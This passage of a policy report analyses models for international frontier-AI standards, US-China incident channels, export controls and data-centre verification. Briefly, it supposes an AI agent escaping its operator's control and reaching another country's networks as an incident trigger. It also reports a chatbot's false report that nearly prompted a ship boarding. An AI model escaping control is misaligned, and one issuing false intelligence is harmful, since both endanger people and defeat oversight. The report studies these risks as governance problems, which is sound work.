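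Altman's forum is closer to FATF, and the comparison is less encouraging. A bank that needs dollars can hardly avoid the American financial system, but a country that loses access to American models can download open-weight ones, including Chinese models, which no forum can take back. Punishing a country is also more expensive for a developer than for a bank. A large bank loses very little by refusing business from a small island, while a developer that leaves a country loses paying customers, possibly to a competitor, so its threat to leave is less credible.

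A more basic problem is that frontier standards constrain developers, while access mainly rewards countries that use AI. Sierra Leone has no frontier developer, so it could accept every rule on training and testing while giving up little, and this would have little effect on safety. China's compliance would matter a great deal, but *A* is small for China because it has strong models of its own.

Making access to frontier models conditional on compliance is better suited to standards that user countries can break in ways that matter. For example, a forum could require governments to report serious incidents or to protect data centres that store a copy of a frontier model. These duties cost money, but a country that wants the latest models has a reason to accept them, and outsiders can partly check whether it complies.

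### Objections to an allied group

#### Acceptance outside the group

Countries that had no say in a standard may reject it, and calling the group a forum of democracies makes rejection more likely. Someone would have to decide which countries count as democracies. Bahrain, a monarchy, signed the Paris Call but would presumably not be invited.

Admitting countries by ability would be easier to defend. Any country could join once its institute could run the agreed tests and was willing to publish the results. Many poorer countries would still be left out at first, so the founding members would need to pay for their training and computing power. New members should also help design the tests, since Kenya's experience in the Network's exercises suggests that membership alone brings little control.

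The group could also take its drafts to a wider meeting. Britain wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026). The G20 includes Brazil, China and India. Member governments could raise objections before the drafts are final, although their leaders would not edit test methods themselves.

Low acceptance abroad does limited harm to some standards. Laboratories elsewhere can use a good, public test method whatever their governments think of its origin. Low acceptance does more harm to a definition or a risk limit, because its value depends on others adopting it too.

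#### Dependence on Washington

In its June 2026 blueprint for a federal framework, OpenAI argued that the United States was particularly well placed to shape global governance. No private company can replicate the federal government's classified intelligence, secure computing, and expertise in defending against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. This is a serious argument for tests of weapons-related abilities, since a good test has to reflect what an attacker would find difficult.

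Access to classified evidence is a better argument for including the United States than for putting it in charge. When the evidence behind a test is classified, other members have to take the result on trust. They would be trusting a government that would lead the drafting, is home to most of the companies in the group, and could withhold the reward for compliance. Political decisions have also changed the name and publishing habits of its institute within a short time.

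Splitting these roles would reduce the risk. The American institute could draft the weapons tests, a panel from several countries could judge compliance, and Britain, which already coordinates the Network, could run the process. The United States is unlikely to let such a panel decide who may use American models, but it might agree to give members notice and reasons before restricting their access. That would lower *q* and still let the United States act in an emergency.

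The allies could also start without the United States, as the Paris signatories did. But the two strongest developers on the Paris list, Anthropic and OpenAI, are American, and the US government could pass laws that conflict with what the group decides.

#### A missing developer country

No version of the allied group includes China, and how much this matters depends on the standard. Members can agree without China on how to measure dangerous abilities, and can use that method to test Chinese models that anyone may download. If they made a standard a condition of sale, Chinese companies would have to meet it in member countries, as they already have to follow EU law in Europe.

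Safety thresholds are harder, although they are Fort's example for this group. A threshold that stops a developer from training or releasing a model delays the developer, and the companies affected would object that their Chinese competitors could use that time to catch up. Rules on sales would not prevent this, because they don't cover a model that a Chinese company trains and uses in China. The signatories could agree that a threshold would take effect only once Chinese developers had accepted an equivalent one, but they would then have to negotiate with China after all.

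## Bringing the United States and China into one process

Fort's second model includes China in the negotiation from the start, in one of two forms. In the wide form, the institutes of the eleven Seoul signatories negotiate standards with a Chinese counterpart. In the narrow form, only the American institute and one Chinese institution negotiate. Fort offers the narrow form because China may not want to join a forum made up mainly of countries aligned with the United States.

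### Reasons for the ratings

Fort gives both forms the same ratings. She rates expertise High because the two countries lead in AI and have many people who know how ISO, IEC and ITU committees work. She rates responsiveness Medium, expecting the two countries to move faster than a traditional standards body because both would gain from calming a dangerous race. The other signatories could mediate, but their presence might also deter China.

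The wide form would probably be slower than the narrow one because more members could block a text. Under a two-thirds rule, eight of the twelve members could pass a text, so the eleven signatories could always pass one without China. China would have little reason to accept that rule and would probably insist on consensus, which would let any of the twelve block a text, compared with only two parties in the narrow form.

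The model also scores Medium on legitimacy. Fort concedes that officials would probably work behind closed doors, without most of industry, civil society or the poorer countries. But she expects each institution to know what people in its own country's AI field want, because it can bring them together. She also expects other countries to copy standards that the two largest AI powers support.

These points in favour are weak when applied to the narrow form. The American institute has no formal role in representing consumers, and China's candidates are research bodies close to the state, so consumer groups might not be represented on either side. The fact that other countries copy a text is also poor evidence of its legitimacy, since a country may adopt it only because the products it buys already follow it.

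Whether Medium is fair also depends on the subject of the standard. A UN scientific panel estimated that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15% (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). Medium is therefore fair for a procedure for accidents at American and Chinese laboratories, since it would cover most of the places where a frontier accident could begin. Low would be more accurate for a definition or a risk limit that other countries are supposed to put into law.

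A Medium rating fits the wide form better than the narrow one because the wide form adds ten participants, though none from Africa or Latin America. The two governments could improve the narrow form with little effort by publishing a draft and taking written comments before they sign, even if the talks stay closed.

### Who could speak for China

When Fort wrote in 2024, China had no official safety institute. She named two institutions that did similar work, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI). A third candidate, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), appeared in February 2025.

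| Institution | Structure | What it could contribute | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAICT | Research academy under the industry ministry | Tests models and works on China's domestic AI standards | Cannot set security policy |
| BAAI | Government-backed research centre | Research and safety evaluations | On the US Entity List, a trade blacklist, since 2025 |
| CnAISDA | Network of existing institutions, including CAICT and BAAI | Represents China abroad and advises the government | Does not test models itself; unclear official status |

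CnAISDA describes itself as China's counterpart to the safety institutes. Singer, Elmgren and Guest found in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (2025) that its main function was to represent China in international discussions. Its contact address is at Tsinghua University, and its experts include Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, and Andrew Yao, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist. Its leaders say they have the government's support. Singer and colleagues found this credible but could not establish CnAISDA's exact relationship with the government.

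CnAISDA's network structure meant the Chinese government did not have to choose one institution over the others. The structure is inconvenient for foreign negotiators, because an agreement with CnAISDA would not settle which member would run a test or whether any ministry would act on the result.

None of the three can make commitments on behalf of the Chinese state. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, authority over AI is spread across the internet regulator, the industry ministry, the state planning commission, the security services and others. The foreign ministry represents China in AI talks but has neither the technical staff nor the rank to direct those bodies.

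Asia Society finds the same gap between expertise and authority in the United States, where the institute that tests models cannot stop a release. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leads the talks with a small staff, and his department has rarely handled AI. An executive order of June 2026 widened the gap. Tanner and colleagues point out that it gave the Treasury and two security agencies the lead on early access to new models and gave NIST, the institute's parent agency, only a consultative role.

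Fort's picture of two institutes negotiating with each other therefore fits neither government. A more workable arrangement would be for the political leaders to agree on a subject and a deadline, and for each to name, in writing, one technical body to prepare the text. CAICT is the most practical choice for China because it tests models and works on standards. In July 2026 it launched an international initiative to pool evaluation methods, so it appears to want foreign partners. CnAISDA could supply experts from its other members.

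The two governments have already tried a dialogue on AI without technical bodies. They held the first meeting in Geneva in May 2024, with White House and State Department officials leading the American side and the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania leading the Chinese side. The dialogue did not continue after the change of administration in Washington. Asia Society blames this mainly on the choice of generalist diplomats. That is plausible, but a new president might also have dropped a channel led by technical experts.

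### The case for including China

The first reason to include both countries is that they both build frontier models. *中美建立AI对话机制背景* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu, cites scores from Stanford's 2026 AI Index for a leaderboard where people compare chatbots' answers. The best American model scored 1503 and the best Chinese model 1464. With a 39-point lead, the American model would win about 56% of direct comparisons (1/(1 + 10^(−39/400))).

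The leaderboard measures which answers people prefer, so it is weak evidence of what models can do in hacking or biological weapons, and the gap in computing power is much wider. But this premise holds even if China is behind the United States, because a Chinese model that trails by some months can still have the abilities that worried American testers some months ago.

The next premise is that a standard binding only one side may put that side at a disadvantage. This is most true of safety thresholds, which are among the hardest standards to verify and can delay a developer while foreign competitors catch up. The disadvantage is much smaller for an incident plan, which costs a large developer a few salaries.

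Finally, shared procedures could prevent an accident or stop it from growing into a conflict. Huxiu retells a CNN story of 18 September 2026 about an American military analyst who used an AI chatbot during the conflict with Iran. The chatbot produced a false report that a Chinese cargo ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and special forces were preparing to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. The Pentagon declined to comment, and a Chinese spokesperson said they knew nothing about it.

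If the report is right, a careful colleague prevented the boarding, and no standard for testing frontier models would have done so. Had the boarding gone ahead, a shared procedure would have mattered an hour later, when the American government needed to explain the mistake to China quickly and be believed. The case therefore supports a common incident procedure much more than it supports common tests.

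Former US officials argued that safety talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). That is a good reason for the United States to take part, but China can see this too and send people who reveal little.

In May 2026, OpenAI supported an international body with China as a member. Its later proposals, a forum for democracies in June and a plan in September, left China out, so any citation of OpenAI's support for inclusion needs a date.

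### The case for keeping China out

The most serious objection is security. A good test for dangerous abilities can teach a rival how to produce them, and questions about an incident can expose a weakness. Fort adds a related political problem, American suspicion that China manipulates international organisations and has used its Belt and Road investment programme to promote standards that favour it. She thinks a small forum could reduce this problem, which seems right for the narrow form of the forum, where China would have no other members to win over.

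Others argue that the United States and its allies should use their lead to write the rules first and let China in later. Bessent came close to this position in May. The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* reports that he doubted there would be any talks if China were ahead, and said the United States would put its own practices and values into the guardrails and "roll those out to the world". Dario Amodei of Anthropic has long argued for keeping advanced chips from China, and he raised chips and access to models again at the G7 summit in Évian.

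Chinese commentators reply that more restrictions will only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency, as Asia Times reported before the September summit. They have an interest in saying so, but the American side also kept chip controls out of the September talks on AI incidents. Chip controls give the United States no leverage over a safety standard if its negotiators will not trade them for safety commitments.

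The record suggests that excluding China allows faster progress. After the Geneva meeting, the United States and China did not hold official talks on AI again for more than two years. In that time the allied institutes formed their network, ran three joint tests and published guidance on evaluation.

Leaving China out saves time only for standards that can work without its participation, such as a test for hacking ability. Allied countries can't write a procedure for exchanging warnings with China unless China helps write it.

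### The talks of 2026

#### Beijing and Washington

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May. On 19 May a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson announced that the two had agreed to hold intergovernmental talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The American government issued no matching statement at the time, which Asia Society took as a sign that it was less prepared.

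Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents when he met Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the next day that China had not said whether it accepted the proposal.

Five days later Xi was in Washington for a summit that produced the clearest written record of the year. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the text each government published. Both texts set up a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a communication channel for incidents. The White House expected the next exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese government "in November 2026".

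The two texts also use different names for the technology. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House announced both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence". The Chinese government's English text still calls it AI. The difference hardly matters for a dialogue, but the two governments would have to agree on what kind of system they mean before they could define a reportable incident.

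American officials played down the summit's result. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) reports that trade representative Jamieson Greer said there were "no specific new AI developments" and that Trump intended to leave the regulation of advanced AI as it was.

#### Shenzhen

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent went further than the September texts. He said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is the closest either government has come to discussing common standards, but it was one official's expectation. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) notes that Bessent gave no starting date for the alert channel and did not explain how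 it would handle alerts.

The presidents met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. They agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), though Trump indicated that they had not discussed what superintelligence meant. China's published account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention guardrails. It mentions AI only when reporting Xi's remark that the two countries should communicate more about safety risks and keep AI under human control.

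The day after the meeting, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). China's account of the meeting does not include this agreement. A much narrower agreement from November 2024 is far better documented. The White House stated in writing that Presidents Biden and Xi had affirmed that people must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

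Trump also used the Shenzhen summit to oppose global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Opposing global rules is compatible with a procedure that only two countries follow, so Washington is probably more likely to accept the narrow form of Fort's model than the wide one. China's preferences are less clear, because it is also promoting its own new international AI organisation. The presidents' next chance to meet is the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

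### Why incident response comes first

Fort suggests incident response and recovery plans as the first subject for the United States and China because they could build trust and set a minimum level of safety in both countries. Each side would also have to concede less than under other standards, because a government can require its developers to prepare for accidents without handing over a model, revealing how it tests for weapons knowledge or agreeing on how much risk is tolerable.

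Both countries already have texts to work from. In October 2026, the American agencies issued their ten practices for incidents involving AI agents. China's national cybersecurity standards committee issued the second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2025. The framework includes a system for grading risks and covers misuse and loss of control. Asia Society considers it the closest thing China has to an official list of frontier risks. The two technical bodies could begin by comparing these documents line by line and noting any incidents that would count as serious under one but minor under the other.

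The United States and China agreed on a channel in September, but Berkowitz observed that nobody had made clear which incidents would justify using it or what each government would have to tell the other. According to Huxiu, the main dispute is over who decides whether an incident seriously threatens national security. If each government decides alone, it will be tempted not to report its most embarrassing incidents.

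Triggers that both sides can observe would reduce that temptation. For example, a government might have to send a warning whenever an AI agent escapes its operator's control and reaches computers in the other country. It might also have to send one whenever a military alert involving the other country's ships or forces turns out to rest on a false AI report, as in the case CNN described. The procedure could require a first notice within a few hours, an update once the developer has contained the problem, and a final account of the cause. Each government should also be able to ask about something it has noticed and receive an answer by a fixed deadline.

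A duty to answer matters because a hotline is useless if calls go unanswered. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that the two governments need a habit of talking before an emergency. Regular drills with invented incidents would help form that habit and show early whether the officials at each end have the authority to reply.

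The procedure also has to cover developers, who will usually notice an incident first. The American practices are voluntary, so a company could wait days before telling its own government, and China would hear even later. A promise to warn the other country within hours is credible only if each government requires its own developers to report at least as quickly.

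## Obstacles to working with a rival state, and the safeguards

Sharing even an incident notice reveals to a rival that a system has failed, and may reveal how to make it fail again. Even after the United States and China agree to write a standard together, export laws limit what their experts can discuss. Each side may suspect the other of manipulating the process, and neither can easily see what happens inside the other's data centres.

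### What a shared test can give away

Rivals have shared safety technology before. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that stop anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authority. Both countries wanted to prevent an accidental war, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, cite this case and look for AI safety work that rivals could share as safely. They assess four risks:

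- The work could make AI more capable everywhere. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers, for example, makes it safer but can also improve its performance.
- It could help one country catch up. Telling models to "think step by step" greatly improved their results on many tasks, so a tester who reveals a technique like this may strengthen the rival's models. A score for a dangerous ability also gives someone who wants that ability a way to measure progress.
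- It could reveal secrets about things other than AI. Researchers who want to estimate what a model could do to a country's computer networks may need detailed knowledge of those networks.
- It could give a hostile participant an opening, such as a chance to hide a backdoor (a secret way in) in shared software.

They then apply these risks to four areas of work.

| Area | Example | Main concern | How to reduce it |
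|---|---|---|---|
| Verification mechanisms | Checking how much computing power a training run used | Inspectors learn about hardware and its weak points; a hidden flaw lets one side fake compliance | Develop the tools in the open and pay people who find flaws |
| Protocols | Safety frameworks, incident reporting | Governments or companies use the process for their own ends | Write down what all sides already know |
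| Infrastructure | Shared software or computing power | The same tools can serve harmful projects; someone tampers with them | Share general testing software such as Inspect and Moonshot |
| Evaluations | Tests of hacking ability | Testers reveal techniques, sensitive knowledge or access to models | Choose less sensitive subjects, such as false or biased content |

Bucknall and colleagues judge that it is less risky for rivals to cooperate on verification and protocols than on infrastructure and evaluations, though they don't think rivals should avoid the riskier two. They did not compare the benefits.

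Most standards are protocols, so the ranking is encouraging for anyone who wants to write one with a rival. But protocols are safe mainly because they record what both sides already know, and one side often knows more about testing for dangerous abilities. An annex listing the most effective ways to draw out a model's abilities might therefore reveal something new to the rival, while a clause that only requires evaluators to try several ways would not.

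The risk therefore depends more on the level of detail than on the area. A guide to reporting statistical error is evaluation work and is harmless, but verification research on chips that record their own use could require each side to explain hardware it would rather keep secret.

Leaks are also hard to recognise as they happen. A request for the exact tasks in a hacking test may come from a scientist who wants to reproduce a result or from an intelligence service. Before the meeting, each delegation should list what it can disclose and have both a tester and a security official check the list, because a security official working alone may forbid harmless details that the standard needs.

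### How the Huawei listing silenced American companies

US export rules cover knowledge as well as goods, so an engineer may need a licence to explain a controlled technology in a meeting. In May 2019 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US export control agency, added the Chinese telecoms company Huawei and 68 of its non-US affiliates to its trade blacklist, the Entity List. BAAI is now on the list too.

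Huawei was helping to write the standards for 5G mobile networks when the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added it to the Entity List. Six days later, BIS issued a temporary licence that let American companies continue that work with Huawei. BIS withdrew this permission in August because it thought other provisions were enough, and published advice that it later rescinded, according to its *Authorization of Certain "Items" to Entities on the Entity List* (2022).

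Companies could not easily tell what they were allowed to say, or to whom. Standards bodies record each proposal's country of origin but generally not each participant's employer, so an engineer might not know that someone from a blacklisted firm was taking part. BIS (2024) later acknowledged that American companies had stopped sharing information in international standards bodies, and that those bodies had begun to see the United States as a poor place to meet.

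BIS needed three attempts to repair the damage. In June 2020 it allowed companies to share low-level technology with Huawei in a standards organisation without a licence. In most of the 22 relevant comments BIS received, respondents warned that uncertainty remained because the rule left out every other company on the Entity List. In September 2022 BIS extended the permission to everyone on the list and added software and some encryption technology, provided the participants intended to publish the standard.

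Even then, the permission removed only the licence requirement under one section of the regulations. Since June 2020 BIS had listed more than 400 further entities under other sections. One organisation expected its lawyers to keep it out of any meeting that a listed company might attend. In July 2024, five years after the Huawei listing, BIS took qualifying standards work out of the export rules altogether.

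The evidence of harm comes largely from companies and standards organisations that wanted looser rules, so the extent of the harm is uncertain. But BIS, which had little reason to exaggerate the damage done by its own rules, concluded that losing influence over standards threatened national security far more than sharing low-level technology did.

### What export rules mean for AI standards

The June 2025 version of BIS's *Patents and standards-related activity* sets two conditions for the exemption. The technology or software must be subject to only the lightest controls, apart from some encryption and space items, and the work must concern a published standard or one that the participants intend to publish.

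A definition, an incident form or a general guide to testing should normally meet both conditions, so BAAI could send an expert to a working group and the Americans there could still speak. But technical details of the most advanced chips usually fall under stricter controls. This is a problem for hardware-based verification, even though Bucknall and colleagues place verification among the easier areas.

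A confidential protocol between two governments would not meet the publication condition, so Americans who disclosed controlled technology while drafting the protocol would need a licence or some other legal basis. The simplest solution is to draft only what both governments are willing to publish, and to arrange licences in advance for any exceptions.

Joint testing faces a newer restriction. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, the United States now requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day the two presidents met in Shenzhen. If a Chinese developer rented such chips remotely for a joint test, the data centre might need a licence, so each side should run tests on its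 own machines.

BIS (2026) stated that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the writing of this rule. The Treasury also leads the American side in the AI talks, so it could ask for an exemption for joint safety tests while negotiating them.

China has its own export controls. In April 2025 it banned exports of dual-use items, meaning goods and technology with both civilian and military uses, to 16 American organisations. It later suspended the ban, and in November 2026 extended the suspension for only two months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026).

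The United States has also suspended a rule that would extend its own controls to affiliates of listed companies. The suspension lasts until 10 January 2027 (BIS, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2026), about when the Chinese one ends. Anyone planning a joint project for the spring should check whether each participating company's owners are listed, as well as the company itself.

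### Does China manipulate standards bodies?

Critics see China's work on standards as part of a plan. The Diplomat's *Is China Stacking the Technology Deck by Setting International Standards?* (2021) describes a "state-directed two-track strategy", with one track aimed at gaining influence in international standards bodies.

China's presence in international standards-setting has grown. Sheehan and Feldgoise (2023), in *What Washington Gets Wrong About China and Technical Standards*, report that China took part in 465 ISO committees and subcommittees in 2005 and 668 in 2021, an increase of 44%. Only Britain and Germany took part in more. China's leadership of committees grew less. In 2021 it held 69 secretariats, the posts that run a committee's work, slightly fewer than in 2016. It ranked sixth, behind Germany, the United States, Britain, France and Japan.

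The number of Chinese proposals is a poor measure of China's influence because the Chinese government pays companies for each one they submit to an international body, which encourages weak proposals that committees quickly reject. *Unpacking the Biden Administration's Strategy for Technical Standards* (2023), from the Washington think tank ITIF, accuses US security officials of misusing NIST's 2019 data on participation by treating more Chinese submissions as more Chinese influence.

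There is less evidence about votes. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that Chinese participants in two telecoms meetings had been instructed to vote for Huawei's proposal, which would be a clear breach of the rules. To find out whether such cases were common, Sheehan and Feldgoise read 15 submissions that private American organisations, mostly industry associations, had sent to NIST. One described undue Chinese influence, and two more said there was reason for concern.

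Some of these organisations may have kept quiet for fear of reprisals in China or an excessive response from Washington. But standards professionals told Sheehan and Feldgoise much the same in private, and the two researchers tentatively conclude that manipulation is rare and mostly unsuccessful. Their evidence is several years old and covers many industries, so it is a weak guide to how Chinese delegates would negotiate about frontier AI.

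Sheehan and Feldgoise find it reassuring that a committee has to agree to a bad standard and companies then have to adopt it voluntarily before it takes effect. If a standard for phone networks only helps Huawei, other companies can ignore it. This protection is weaker for safety standards, because a bad one may be too lenient and developers would be glad to adopt it. If a law cites that standard, they can also use it to show that they comply with the law.

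Protectionism is a better-founded concern. Under World Trade Organization rules, countries are supposed to prefer international standards to domestic ones. China can push a domestic standard through the ITU, whose procedures are weaker than ISO's, and then require foreign companies in China to follow it because it is now international.

A broad definition of safety would make it easier to use a joint AI standard to export rules on political speech. Zhang and colleagues note that China's 2023 rules on generative AI require providers to show that their models uphold "core socialist values". A joint standard should therefore name the harms it covers.

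#### China's complaint of exclusion

China has accused the United States of closing off standard setting. ITIF's *America's National Security Concerns Over China Shouldn't Imperil Its Leadership* (2023) calls this a fair charge of hypocrisy, because the United States condemns China for the same thing. But it says the two cases are not equivalent, since China closes many of its own standards efforts to foreigners by design, while the American restrictions were more of an accident.

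The American government has conceded many of the facts behind the complaint. BIS wrote in 2024 that its export controls had introduced "an element of non-openness" that standards organisations are not supposed to have. Sheehan and Feldgoise also wanted faster visas for foreigners attending standards meetings in the United States. Since then, the allied institutes have built a network without China, and the American institute is tasked with helping to ensure US dominance of AI standards. A Chinese critic could reasonably call that a state-directed strategy too.

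China's complaint is less convincing where its own committees keep foreigners out. A fair remedy would be for each country to publish its domestic drafts on the agreed subject and let the other's experts comment on them.

#### Rules that apply to everyone

A committee can guard against manipulation without singling out China. It could require test results with every proposal, which would discourage companies from submitting proposals just to collect a subsidy. It could also record who employs each participant, which would also have helped American engineers after the Huawei listing.

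Voting is harder to protect. A secret ballot would make it difficult for a government to check whether its experts had followed instructions, but it would also hide voting patterns that expose a bloc. When individual experts vote on technical choices, secrecy is probably worth that drawback. Everyone expects delegates who represent governments to follow instructions, so their votes should be public.

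If the United States and China negotiate alone, bloc voting does not arise, and a party that wanted to weaken the text would more likely use delay or vague wording. A fixed deadline helps against delay. Both sides can find vague wording by applying the draft to the same hypothetical case before signing and comparing their answers.

### Why a data centre is hard to inspect

The aviation and nuclear inspectors in Altman's precedents have something physical to examine. A nuclear inspector can measure the uranium that enters and leaves an enrichment plant to check that none is missing. Training a model leaves no comparable material, and it produces files that the developer can copy.

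Counting chips helps only a little, because the same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions. Suppose a data centre runs 50,000 chips for 100 days, which gives 5 million chip-days. The developer declares that 2 million went to training and 3 million to serving customers. An inspector who counts the chips can confirm the total, but cannot tell whether some of those 3 million trained a second, undeclared model.

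To find out how chips are being used, an inspector would need either the operator's logs, which the operator could falsify, or hardware that records how the chips are working. Bucknall and colleagues say such hardware is at an early stage and would have to resist physical tampering. They suggest spot checks on chip shipments as a backup. An inspector on site could also learn what security systems protect the building, which gives a government good reason to refuse entry.

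The Open Skies Treaty is a partial model for how rival states could inspect each other while limiting what they reveal. It let countries fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution, and the country being observed could inspect the aircraft first. An AI version might be a sealed device that reports only whether a data centre has exceeded an agreed amount of training. Both sides would have to trust the device, so they would probably have to build it together and let outsiders search it for flaws.

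Until something like this works, the two countries should start with standards that need little or no inspection. The comparison below lists standards roughly in order of how much verification they need, starting with the least.

| Kind of standard | How the other side can check | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Terminology | Read official documents | Very little |
| Test method for public models | Run the same test | Whether testers also use the method on closed models |
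| Incident notices | Compare notices with effects it notices itself | Incidents that stay inside one company |
| Safety procedures | Read the developer's published framework | Whether staff follow it |
| Tests before release | Ask for results, or for access to the model | Whether the developer tested the version it released |
| Limits on training | Inspect data centres or install monitoring hardware | Undeclared training elsewhere |

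The safety thresholds that Fort assigns to the allies could fall into either of the last two rows. A threshold for releasing a model is easier to check than one for training it, because other countries can at least test the released model.

### Comparing the safeguards

Choosing a narrow subject is the easiest safeguard and helps with every obstacle. If the two governments discuss only incidents in which an AI agent crosses into the other country's networks, they have few secrets to protect and need only a short legal review. But a narrow agreement may leave out the greatest dangers. A timetable for adding subjects would help, provided each addition requires a new decision.

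The parties can cover more topics if they sort information into tiers. The text of a standard might be public, contact details and incident notices might go only to the two governments, and each country could keep its most sensitive tests to itself. The middle tier causes the most trouble because it doesn't meet the publication condition in American export law and people will argue about what belongs there. It should be small, and the parties should settle its legal basis in advance.

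A neutral host can keep the official text, organise meetings and record who said what. This mainly reduces suspicion about procedure. It does not prevent leaks, because a delegate who hears a secret learns as much in Singapore as in Washington. Singapore has run joint tests, but the November rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips there, except to qualifying American-owned users. Singapore could therefore host a secretariat more easily than a shared computing centre.

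Using open-weight models for joint tests protects against leaks and sudden changes in the law. A joint test that depended on Anthropic's restricted models in June 2026 would have had to wait until the US government lifted its export restrictions on 30 June (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Open-weight models avoid this delay because each side can keep a copy and repeat the other's results at home. The drawback, as in the Network's first joint tests, is that the strongest models are usually closed.

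The remaining option is for each country to write its own text around a shared core. This requires the least trust, and governments have already moved partway towards it without negotiating. Zhang and colleagues find that Chinese, European and American state policies increasingly combine tests of dangerous abilities with rapid incident reports. China's guidelines on emergencies involving generative AI, issued in September 2025, divide incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity.

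In settling rules for incident reporting, the core would find common definitions of reportable events more useful than a common deadline. California requires a report within 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's law allows 72 hours for safety incidents, and the EU's Code of Practice allows 48 hours for disrupted infrastructure. A company could meet all three deadlines by always reporting within 24 hours, but it would still have to work out which events count under each set of rules.

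Similar structures can also hide disagreement. Zhang and colleagues point out that China's existing measures mainly target harmful content and security problems, not catastrophes. Parallel texts can diverge further when one country revises its own, so the two technical bodies would need to compare them regularly, perhaps once a year.

For a first agreement, a narrow subject and a fully public text offer the most protection for the least effort. If the two governments cannot accept identical wording, a shared core is the next best choice. Public models are useful once the work includes testing. A neutral host is worth the expense only if the two sides cannot agree on where to meet or who keeps the records.

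### Sorting four subjects

The four risks that Bucknall and colleagues describe can help a delegation decide what to share. The low and high ratings used here are illustrative and not theirs. If every risk is low, the delegation should share the whole text. If a high risk comes from details that the drafters can remove, the delegation should share the rest, provided it is still useful. If a high risk comes from the substance, the delegation should withhold the text.

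| Subject | Makes AI more capable | Helps the rival catch up | Reveals other secrets | Allows sabotage | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form and severity scale for incident notices | Low | Low | Low | Low | Share |
| Rules for protecting model files from theft | Low | Low | High in the details | Medium | Share in part |
| Test of hacking ability | Low | High in the techniques | High in the tasks | Medium | Share in part |
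| Questions and scoring guide for a biological weapons test | Low | High | High | Low | Withhold |

The blank incident form can be public. It might have fields for when the incident began, the kind of system involved, the harm caused, whether the incident is ongoing and whom to call. A completed form is more sensitive and should go only to the other government. It can leave out how to reproduce the failure until the developer has fixed it, unless the other country needs that information to protect itself.

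To protect model files, the two countries could agree that developers should limit who can copy them, record every copy and test their defences regularly. Each developer's network layout and test results should stay secret. Bucknall and colleagues also see room for common security frameworks, and compare them with international encryption standards, which countries adopted while keeping their own systems private. Intelligence services may object even to the general rules, since better protection would make a rival's models harder to steal.

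For hacking tests, the sides could share rules on sample sizes, logs and reporting, and try them out on an open-weight model using software flaws that vendors have already patched. They should withhold tasks based on unpatched flaws, the best techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and detailed results for closed models. Keeping the tasks secret also keeps the test valid, because a model trained on them will score too high.

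The biological weapons test is different because removing the questions and the scoring guide would leave nothing to share. NIST's public draft on uplift already gives general advice on measuring how much a model helps its user. Chinese testers can read it and write their own questions for Chinese models.

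## Using ISO and IEC, where every country may take part

If the United States and China agreed on a form for incident notices, other countries could copy it but would have had no say in its contents. Fort's third model would give them a say by having the safety institutes work through SC 42, the ISO and IEC subcommittee on AI.

### Fort's globally inclusive model

Fort gives the institutes their smallest role here, as advisers and occasional drafters, because SC 42 already has its own members, officers and rules. The institutes would also have to work with countries that have no institute, such as Rwanda and the Philippines.

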